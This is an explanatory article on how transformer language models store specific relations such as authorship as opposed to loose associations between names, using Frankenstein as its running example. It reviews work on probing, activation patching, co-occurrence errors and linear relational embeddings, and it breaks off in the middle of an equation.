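# How language models represent specific relations between entities, such as authorship, as opposed to generic association

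## Facts as triples, and how a transformer recalls one

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Because much of that writing states facts, the most likely continuation is often true. Given "Frankenstein was written by", a capable model continues with "Mary Shelley". This answer alone doesn't show whether the model has stored the specific fact that Mary Shelley wrote the book, or only a strong link between two names that often appear together, with nothing to mark the link as authorship rather than marriage or parody.

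The first possibility involves a relation, a specific connection between two things, such as "wrote" or "is the capital of". The second involves an association, a graded link between two entities that leaves the kind of connection open. *Frankenstein* is a convenient test case because several people are connected to it in different ways. Mary Shelley wrote the novel. Her husband, Percy Shelley, wrote the preface to the first edition of 1818. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Preface*, a scholarly note to the text, he wrote four new paragraphs as if in Mary's hand after the publisher agreed terms in August 1817. Mary confirmed in her 1831 introduction, which the university also reproduces, that he wrote the preface, though only as far as she could recollect. James Whale directed the 1931 film. Anna, an invented reader, enjoyed the book. No training text mentions her, so a model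 can have information about her only from its prompt.

Researchers usually write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (novel) | author | Mary Shelley |
| *Frankenstein* (1818 edition) | author of foreword | Percy Shelley |
| *Frankenstein* (1931 film) | director | James Whale |
| Anna | enjoyed | *Frankenstein* (novel) |

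The second row uses a relation from an existing database, CityGraph's *author of foreword (P2679)*, which is reserved for someone who wrote a book's preface and none of the rest. The third row has a different subject from the first because the film and the novel are separate things that share a name. A model given only the word "Frankenstein" also has to handle that ambiguity.

Researchers also used triples to test models. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) rewrote each fact as a sentence with a missing word, then scored a model by how high it ranked the true word among all the words in a fixed vocabulary. They assumed that a model with more factual knowledge would rank the true words higher.

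Later work reversed the procedure and had models write the triples. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. They prompted it for facts about one entity, then about the entities in the answers, and so on. The project's public entry for the novel, *Frankenstein by Mary Shelley*, lists Mary Shelley under "author", the 1931 film under "adaptation" and William Godwin under "dedicatedTo". It also includes "openToPublic: yes", a relation better suited to places than to novels. A second entry, *Frankenstein (first edition)*, lists Percy Shelley's preface under "notableFor", a relation so loose that it comes close to plain association, and only the words "Preface by" in the object specify what he did.

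Such oddities seem to be a minority. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a newer collection of 38.4 million triples with about 207,600 distinct relations, and human judges found 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true. So a language model can write out facts with the relation named, and mostly get them right. But a model might output (*Frankenstein*, author, Mary Shelley) even if nothing inside it is structured like a triple, so we have to examine its internals to find out how it represents the fact.

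### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as a sum of three vectors, the first of which is the same token's state one layer earlier:

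$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell}(i) = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}(i) + \mathbf{a}_{\ell}(i) + \mathbf{m}_{\ell}(i)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $\mathbf{m}$ from its MLP. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, write the contribution of head $h$ at position $t$ as

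$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

Here $V_h(j)$ is what the head reads at position $j$, $\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight it gives to that position, and the matrix $W_{O,h}$ converts the weighted sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, transforms each token's vector separately, using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

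Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the final word "by" receives from "Frankenstein" must travel through attention heads. Information also moves only forwards, so what the model computes about the book at "Frankenstein" cannot depend on the relation, which is named later. For example, the hidden states at "Frankenstein" are identical at every layer in "Frankenstein was written by" and "Frankenstein was directed by".

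### Reading a hidden state and replacing it

The simplest way to examine a hidden state is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The probe multiplies the state $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and converts the result into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = g(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

One could, for instance, collect the states at the word "by" from many prompts about writing and many about directing, and train a probe to tell them apart. Popovič and Färber did something similar with the outputs of individual attention heads. They trained each probe on five examples of each of five relations. The best probes identified the right relation about 90% of the time in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 20% for guessing.

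A result like that shows that information about the relation is present, but not that the model depends on it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe's failure is even less informative, since a different kind of probe might have succeeded; *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls such failure poor evidence of absence. The same work, crediting Levinstein and Herrmann, adds that a probe may respond to some other feature that happened to correlate with the intended one in the training examples. For example, a probe trained to detect authorship by contrasting novels with films might detect only that the subject is a book.

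To find out whether the model uses what a hidden state contains, researchers change the state and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace it with a state from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the technique's other names. The example in *PatchLens* (2026) takes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but researchers overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause that answer in the Colosseum prompt. If the output stays at "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts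 lies elsewhere, and the researchers try another layer or position.

A patch moves everything in the state at once. Suppose a patch from a run on "Dracula was written by" changes the answer for *Frankenstein* to "Bram Stoker". This would show that the model uses the state at the title, but it would not distinguish the relation of authorship from a general link between *Dracula* and Stoker, because the patch carries both. Distinguishing them requires two prompts with the same subject but different relations.

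### The three-step account of 2023

Geva and her colleagues used interventions of this kind to trace how a model recalls a fact, from input to output. They studied two open models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers and GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on about 1,200 prompts each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and they reported averages over many relations, with no separate figures for authorship. Their account of recall has three steps.

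The first step is subject enrichment, in which the hidden state at the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject over successive layers. The researchers applied the model's own output step to intermediate states, which converts each state into a ranking of vocabulary words. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the words ranked high for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure enrichment systematically, they took the top 50 tokens and, after removing common words, counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's initial token vectors, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Most of the enrichment came from the early MLPs. When the researchers deleted the MLP contributions to the subject's last token over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2,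 the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%, while deleting the attention contributions lowered it by less than 30%.

That measure counts any word that appears in text about the subject, however the two are related. "Stark" counts as an attribute of Iron Man whether or not the state indicates that Stark is the man in the suit. The evidence for enrichment is therefore evidence that associated words become available at the subject. It doesn't establish whether the state also marks how each word relates to the subject.

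In the second step, the relation reaches the final position. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, in which they set the attention weights from the final position to chosen earlier positions to zero, over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer dropped. Cutting off the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", reduced it by 35 to 45%, and cutting off the subject reduced it by up to 60%. The relation's words mattered most in earlier layers and the subject in the middle and upper layers, whichever came first in the sentence. The final position therefore already contains information about the relation by the time it draws on the subject.

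In the third step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers read the enriched subject and write the requested attribute into the final position. The researchers counted an extraction whenever a layer's attention output most favoured the word the model went on to predict. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the same test on MLP outputs. Extraction needs both the subject and the other words in the prompt, since blocking attention to the subject cut the attention figure to 30.2% and blocking attention to the other words cut it to 31.5%.

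In the subject's own state, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, and the output of the attention heads moved it to first place. Extraction also depended on the first step, in which the model enriches the subject's state. When the researchers gave the later attention layers an early, unenriched version of that state, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

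Some factual content appears to be stored in the attention heads themselves. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose fixed matrices, applied to one of the subject's token vectors, put the attribute among the top ten outputs. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread across 150 heads. Because a head's matrices are the same for every prompt, its mapping from subject to attribute doesn't depend on the relation. Within such a head, the relation information at the final position can affect only how much weight the subject receives.

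The experiments did not single out authorship, so applying their account to *Frankenstein* is an inference. Early MLPs would add information about Shelley, Whale, monsters and Gothic fiction to the state at the end of "Frankenstein". The words "was written by" would shape the state at "by", and upper attention heads would then extract "Mary" from the subject's state. The subject's state is the same whether the prompt asks for a writer or a director, so the choice between Shelley and Whale has to come afterwards. The 2023 experiments show where that choice happens but not how the relation determines it.

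The researchers acknowledge two limits to this account. Converting intermediate states into vocabulary words only approximates their content, and is least reliable in the early layers. Attention knockout can miss information that has already moved between positions at a lower layer, so they blocked several layers at a time.

Later work has kept the outline of this account but revised its details. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that models built on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, concentrate factual associations more in attention than in the MLPs. Where an experiment locates a fact may also be a poor guide to where it can be changed. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, describe work by Hase and colleagues, who altered stored facts by editing layers other than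 those causal tracing had identified. The single chain from subject to relation to extraction also now looks too simple. Popovič and Färber, reviewing the studies since 2023, describe recall as the sum of several mechanisms that act at the subject, the relation's words and the final position, each making a separate contribution to the answer.

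## What separates a specific relation from an association, and how behaviour can show it

A model that completes "Frankenstein was written by" with "Mary Shelley" could be using any of three kinds of stored information, which differ in how much the relation named in the prompt can change the answer. Let $\mathrm{score}(o \mid s, r)$ be how strongly the model favours object $o$ when a prompt names subject $s$ and relation $r$.

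Under the association hypothesis, the model stores only how closely two entities are linked:

$$\mathrm{score}(o \mid s, r) = A(s, o)$$

The relation doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every question about *Frankenstein* favours the same answer.

Under the property hypothesis, the model stores coarse features of the subject, such as "a person who helped to make X":

$$\mathrm{score}(o \mid s, r) = P(s, c(r), o)$$

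Here $c(r)$ is the broad class the relation belongs to. Author, author of foreword and director all belong to the class of people who helped make a work, so questions about these three relations get the same answer. Year of publication belongs to another class, so a question about it gets a different answer.

Under the relation hypothesis, the answer can differ for every combination of subject and relation:

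$$\mathrm{score}(o \mid s, r) = R(s, r, o)$$

Each formula includes the one before it as a special case. A correct answer that is also the subject's strongest associate therefore fits all three hypotheses, and only questions for which they predict different answers can tell them apart. The correct hypothesis may also vary from fact to fact. A model could represent the authorship of *Frankenstein* as a relation but only loosely associate an obscure novel with its author.

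### Five tests on the Frankenstein cast

The table applies five tests to people connected with *Frankenstein*, on the assumption that Mary Shelley is the person most closely linked with the novel in training text. She dedicated it to her father, William Godwin.

| Test | Prompt | Association predicts | Property predicts | Relation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different relation gives a different object | "The preface to the 1818 edition of Frankenstein was written by" | Mary Shelley | Mary Shelley | Percy Shelley |
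| The two roles are not interchangeable | "Did William Godwin dedicate Frankenstein to Mary Shelley?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The object is of the right type | "Frankenstein was written by" | Any strong associate, such as "monster" | A person, perhaps the wrong one | Mary Shelley |
| The fact supports inferences | "The father of the author of Frankenstein was" | Mary Shelley | Mary or Percy Shelley | William Godwin |
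| Negation changes the answer | "Frankenstein was not written by" | Mary Shelley | Mary Shelley | Some other name |

Changing the relation is the most direct test, but the name should still refer to the same work. Given "Frankenstein was directed by", a model with only an association would answer "Mary Shelley", and one that had stored the relation would answer "James Whale". But a model might also answer wrongly because it took the name to mean the novel rather than the film. A prompt about the preface avoids this problem because the preface is part of the same book.

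A more flexible kind of association can pass even this test. The words of a prompt have associates of their own, and "directed" goes with the names of film directors whatever the film. Adding this to the association formula gives

$$\mathrm{score}(o \mid s, r) = A(s, o) + B(r, o)$$

Such a model could answer "James Whale" because his name is associated with both "Frankenstein" and "directed", without storing that he directed the film. But since $B$ doesn't depend on the subject, replacing one relation with another must shift the balance between two candidate answers by the same amount for every subject. No fixed shift can work for two of the Shelleys' books. Mary wrote *Frankenstein* and Percy wrote its preface, while Percy wrote the verse in *Posthumous Poems* (1824) and Mary wrote its preface. Asking about the preface instead of the main text therefore has to change the answer from Mary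 to Percy for *Frankenstein* and from Percy to Mary for *Posthumous Poems*. A model that answers all four questions correctly must have stored more than a sum of word associations.

Authorship is a poor choice for testing roles, because a model can distinguish the author from the book by type alone. Dedication connects two people, so the type of the answer doesn't help. The type test is weak for a similar reason. A person's name after "written by" counts against a bare association, but the property hypothesis also predicts it. Whether a model can recall a title from an author as well as an author from a title is a separate question.

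The inference test checks whether a model draws the conclusions that follow from a fact. If Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, then its author was a woman and William Godwin's daughter. Neither conclusion follows if we know only that she is linked to the novel, because Percy Shelley and James Whale are linked to it too. When a prompt negates the relation, almost any other name is acceptable, so the negation test measures whether the probability of "Mary Shelley" falls.

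All five tests also work on facts that a prompt supplies. After "Anna enjoyed Frankenstein", a model that relied on association might name Anna as the author, because the prompt mentions her with the book. A model that distinguished enjoying a book from writing it would still name Mary Shelley, and could infer that Anna enjoyed a book by her.

No study has tested all of these predictions on authorship, but researchers have run comparable tests on other relations, starting with tests for the errors that association should cause.

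### Errors that follow co-occurrence

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same document. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied four open models, the largest being GPT-J, on facts covering 41 relations. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could count how often each subject and object co-occurred in the training data.

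They also built a baseline that used no language model. For each subject, it chose the object with the highest co-occurrence count. When they restricted the candidates to objects that occur with the relation in question, this baseline got about 60% of the facts right, matching GPT-J. That accuracy therefore requires only association and a list of suitable answers.

In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the model's answer co-occurs with the subject in more documents than the correct answer does. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the right answer, in 1,744. The share of such failures rose from 0% for facts whose subject almost always appears with the right object to 95% for facts whose subject almost never does. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because if the right answer never appears with the subject, nearly any wrong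 answer will have a higher count. Rare pairs also give a model few chances to learn the fact in any form, so low accuracy on them fits all three hypotheses.

Larger and newer models make fewer such errors but still make them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one, and asks the model to choose. The team tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search, each with less and more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

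The researchers also asked separately about the two facts each choice depended on. With little reasoning, Claude answered both correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors. So a wrong answer to a question that involves inference or negation doesn't show that the relation is missing, because the model may hold the fact and fail to apply it.

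General fame did not explain the errors. The ruled-out scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of all questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that particular links, such as one between a scientist and an award, override the deciding fact. They inferred this from the models' behaviour, since they had no access to the models' internals or training data.

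Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the influence of such links by experiment. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one, then gave three open models further training in which one shared fact appeared more often with one person than with the other. The greater the imbalance, the more each model favoured the person who had appeared more often with that fact. The effect was about ten times as steep in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. Because the researchers set the frequencies, this is better evidence of a causal effect than Kang and Choi's correlations.

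A strong association doesn't always produce an error. Tong and colleagues asked a model to describe both scientists in a pair with respect to an attribute they shared, and compared how often it mentioned that attribute for each. The gap averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model had answered wrongly and 32 for those it had answered correctly. Association was present in both groups, but the rest of the question outweighed it only when the model answered correctly.

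A model's confidence also does not distinguish a specific relation from an association. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace. The more reliably surnames predicted these facts, the worse standard methods became at detecting false answers, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. They also tested GPT-5 and three other models on real questions. Answers were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the entities in the question and the answer shared more Wikipedia articles.

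Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate was the share of all names on either the true list or the model's list that were invented or missing. It exceeded 98% in all three models for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The prompt did not allow the models to decline, which probably increased the number of invented names.

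Yet GPT-4o could often recognise authors whom it could not name. When asked to pick the true team from a list with three other teams from the same field, it chose correctly 79% of the time for the least cited papers, after correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model holds much of this knowledge but fails to retrieve it. They may be right, but recognition is weak evidence of a stored relation. The wrong teams generally had no connection with the paper, so the model could have picked the right one using any kind of link between team and paper. In a harder version, the researchers replaced a true author with one of the first author's real collaborators, and accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. A test of authorship itself would use wrong options who are connected to the same paper in other roles, such as its editor or someone who published a reply to it.

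### An experiment with invented facts

With real facts, researchers cannot fully control what a model learned or which sentences it learned from. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, therefore invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. For instance, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They taught these facts to existing models by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of texts.

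They wrote two sets of texts. The Narrative set states each fact in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The Referencing set conveys the facts indirectly, in three formats. In one, a passage assigns colours to four cities, Copperton being green, and then states that the capital of Andoria is green. The other two are multiple-choice questions in which the answer is only a letter. The wrong cities and the colours or letters change at random. The aim was to stop the model from learning only that "Andoria" and "Copperton" go together.

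To see what the models had learned, the researchers calculated two ratios. Here $o'$ is a random object of the same type as the right one, and $\neg r$ is the negated relation:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(o \mid s, r)}{p(o' \mid s, r)} \qquad\qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(o \mid s, r)}{p(o \mid s, \neg r)}$$

Suppose the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 and "Northbridge" 0.003 after "The capital city of Andoria is". After "The capital city of Andoria is not", it gives "Copperton" 0.75. Its comparison ratio is 0.90 / 0.003 = 300, and its negation ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. For the same three probabilities, a second model gives 0.60, 0.002 and 0.02. Its comparison ratio is also 300, but its negation ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. Both models give the correct city a much higher probability than the other city, but only the second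 makes the correct city much less likely after "not".

Models trained on the Narrative text resembled the first of these examples, with high comparison ratios and negation ratios close to 1. Training on the Referencing text raised both ratios clearly above 1. The researchers then put questions of five kinds to the models, each preceded by five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models, with the score that random choice among the possible answers would earn:

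| Question | LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | Gemma 7B, Narrative | Gemma 7B, Referencing | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("Which animal is Copperton famous for?") | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 5 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 | 25 |
| Reversed ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 | 5 |
| Indirect (which of two cities' animals runs faster) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 | 50 |
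| Two-step ("Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?") | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 | 5 |

Model size made little difference. On two-step questions, LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 35.0% after the Narrative text and 91.2% after the Referencing text. The Referencing text's advantage was smaller with recent facts from Wikipedia instead of invented ones, at 74.6% against 61.3% on multi-step questions for the 8-billion-parameter model.

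Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly co-occurrence from the Narrative text and true facts from the Referencing text. The scores are evidence that the models differed in what they could do, but this difference could have other causes.

One rival explanation for the negation ratios is that language models handle negation badly in general. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, who found that GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were often insensitive to negation. Larger models did no better or did worse, and only fine-tuning on instructions helped. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same models responded to "not" after the Referencing text. The Narrative text includes the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" almost exactly as the probe uses it, so after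 enough repetitions a model might complete the familiar string and ignore an inserted "not". In the Referencing text, the same opening words are followed by a colour, never a city. Negation ratios for facts the models had already learned, such as the capital of France, would show what value to expect from a well-learned fact.

Models may also fail two-step questions because they have trouble combining facts, not because of how they store each one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that recalled newly taught facts perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them in a single step. They did well when they wrote out their reasoning. Success with written reasoning doesn't settle how a model stores the facts either, because the model can then turn a two-step question into two simple ones, and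 the Narrative models answered simple questions perfectly.

The two sets of texts differ in more than co-occurrence. Two of the three Referencing formats are questions, which resemble the final tests, while the Narrative text contains none. According to the paper's appendix, training on the multiple-choice format makes the multiple-choice score meaningless. The Referencing passages also set the right city against wrong ones, which gives the model practice in telling them apart. And they do not seem to remove co-occurrence altogether. The true capital appears in every passage about its country, but if the three wrong cities are drawn at random each time from the other 19, each appears in only about 16% of them, so "Andoria" would still appear with "Copperton" more often than with any other city.

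Some of the evidence avoids these problems. The researchers reset the fine-tuned parameters to their original values a few layers at a time and checked which skills disappeared. Within a single Narrative-trained model, answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third.

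They used this finding to improve training on the Narrative text alone. After a first round of training, they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained again on the same sentences. The two-step score of LLaMA 3 8B rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Since the text did not change, its format cannot explain the gain, which suggests that the easier form of learning had limited the more useful one. The score was still far below the 92.5% reached after Referencing training.

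Applying any of this to authorship is an inference. Sentences of the form "Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley" correspond to the Narrative text. The novel also appears in essays, biographies and library catalogues that identify its author indirectly, so the text about it in a large model's training data is much more varied than text generated from ten templates.

### Exact recall, heuristics and guesswork

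A model may also answer correctly without having stored anything about the subject. Someone who has never heard of Astrid Lindgren could guess from her name that she was born in Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce PRISM, a method for sorting a model's completions into four groups, and applies it to GPT-2 XL and to Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

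Three questions determine which group a completion belongs to. The first is whether the prompt calls for a fact. If it doesn't, the completion is generic language modelling, such as predicting the next word of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence. The second is whether the answer is stable, meaning it ranks among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. An answer that appears for only one wording counts as guesswork. The third, which applies only to stable answers, is whether a superficial cue could have produced them.

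They looked for three such cues: a name that suggests a nationality, a prompt that favours one answer whatever the subject, and an answer contained in the subject itself. To collect clear cases of heuristics, they used invented subjects, about which a model can have no facts. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi" because of the name, and Canada as that of "Balo Windhair" because the prompt's wording favours Canada. It gave Hell as the place "Olre Hellspirit" came from. To count as exact recall, an answer had to be correct, stable and about a well-known subject, with none of these cues present. For GPT-2 XL, 1,322 completions covering 191 facts qualified.

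The four groups differ inside the model. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in which they added noise to the subject's words, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the answer. For exact recall, the MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the final token mattered more. For heuristics, no single position stood out.

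Attention knockout, which Geva and her colleagues had used, also separated the groups in GPT-2 XL. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, and almost not at all for heuristics. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, which include those that name the relation, lowered that probability by 15 to 45% for exact recall, compared with about 50% for guesswork.

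When Saynova and colleagues mixed examples of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the averaged causal-tracing results looked like those for exact recall alone. This matters for the three-step account of recall because Geva and colleagues drew their prompts from CounterFact, which doesn't separate the three groups. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that may rely on heuristics and only about 478 that may be exact recall. They consider the account largely valid, but think its figures average over exact recall and guesswork.

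PRISM's seven relations don't include authorship, but the same cues would apply. A model can get the author of *The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin* from the title alone. The title *Frankenstein* gives no clue that Mary Shelley wrote it, so a stable correct answer for that book would probably count as exact recall.

Even exact recall in this sense could come from an association. PRISM excludes answers that the name or the wording could have produced, but it doesn't check whether a different relation gives the same subject a different object. Six of its seven relations have places as their objects, and the same place is often the answer to several of them. GPT-2 XL's completion of "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore" counts as exact recall, but a strong association between Thomas Ong and Singapore would produce the same word. Such associations may be one reason the words outside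 the subject mattered so little in this group.

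## Relations as linear maps from subject to object

A language model might represent each relation as a function that takes the hidden state for a subject and returns the state that produces the object, with one function for capitals, another for currencies and so on. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether these functions could be linear, loosely meaning that they multiply the subject's state by a matrix and add a constant vector. In GPT-J, this worked well for about half of the 47 relations they tried. They call such a function a linear relational embedding (LRE), a name they took from Paccanaro and Hinton (2001).

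### Computing the map

Suppose a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer. Let $\mathbf{o}$ be the state at the last token of the prompt after the final layer, which the model converts into the first token of its answer. We can write the computation between these two states as a function $F$, so that $\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s})$. This function includes many layers of attention and MLPs, and it need not be linear.

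Close to any one point, though, a smooth function is nearly linear. Near the state $\mathbf{s}_i$ of an example subject,

$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_i) + J_i(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the $j$th number in $\mathbf{o}$ changes as the $k$th number in $\mathbf{s}$ increases. Researchers can calculate it from the model without training anything. The approximation is only sure to hold for states very close to that of Miles Davis, but the hypothesis is that roughly the same matrix works for every other musician.

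To test this, Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian for eight example subjects of a relation and averaged the results:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(\mathbf{s}_i) - J_i\mathbf{s}_i\big)$$

They then multiplied the matrix by a number $\beta$, which gives the LRE:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

The matrix $W$ determines which features of the subject's state affect the answer, and how. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every subject, so it can favour instruments over other words but can't make the answer for a trumpeter differ from the answer for a guitarist. The number $\beta$ corrects the scale of $W$, whose averaged slopes are too shallow, partly because GPT-J normalises the length of its vectors between layers. In four relations the researchers checked, the model's state changed between 2.5 and 4.3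 times as much from one subject to another as $W$ predicted. They chose $\beta = 2.25$ for all relations in GPT-J. With that value, the map gave the model's own answer for 59% of subjects, averaged over relations, compared with 43% for $\beta = 1$ and 17% for $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the constant.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different version in which the constant also depends on $\beta$. The prediction is the average output for the example subjects, plus $\beta$ times an adjustment for how the new subject differs from them. If $\beta$ is too small, the average dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

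A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, and that the two numbers in $\mathbf{o}$ are the scores for "Mary" and "Bram" as the next word after "was written by". The example subjects are *Frankenstein*, with state $(3, 1)$ and output $(6, 2)$, and *Dracula*, with state $(1, 3)$ and output $(-1, 7)$. Their Jacobians and the average are

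$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

For *Frankenstein*, $J_1\mathbf{s}_1 = (2, 1)$, which leaves $(6, 2) - (2, 1) = (4, 1)$. For *Dracula*, $J_2\mathbf{s}_2 = (1, 2)$, which leaves $(-1, 7) - (1, 2) = (-2, 5)$. The average of the two remainders is $\mathbf{b} = (1, 3)$, so the constant favours "Bram".

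Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, which was not used in the calculation, has state $(2, 1)$, and multiplying this by $W$ gives $(1.5, 0)$. With $\beta = 1$ the prediction is $(2.5, 3)$, which gives the wrong answer, "Bram". Raising $\beta$ to 2 changes the prediction to $(4, 3)$, which gives the correct answer, "Mary". With $\beta = 2$, the map also gives $(6, 2)$ for *Frankenstein* and $(0, 8)$ for *Dracula*, close to the model's own outputs.

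### Which relations have a good map

Hernandez and colleagues collected more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations: 26 factual (a country's capital), 8 commonsense (the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and 7 concerning biases (the gender a model associates with an occupation). They tested only facts that the model completed correctly, and repeated each test 24 times with different example subjects.

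Their first measure is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top answer. Their second measure, causal effect, tests whether the model uses the information that the map describes. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they take the output state $\mathbf{o}'$ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and run the map backwards to find the change in the subject's state that should produce it:

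$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

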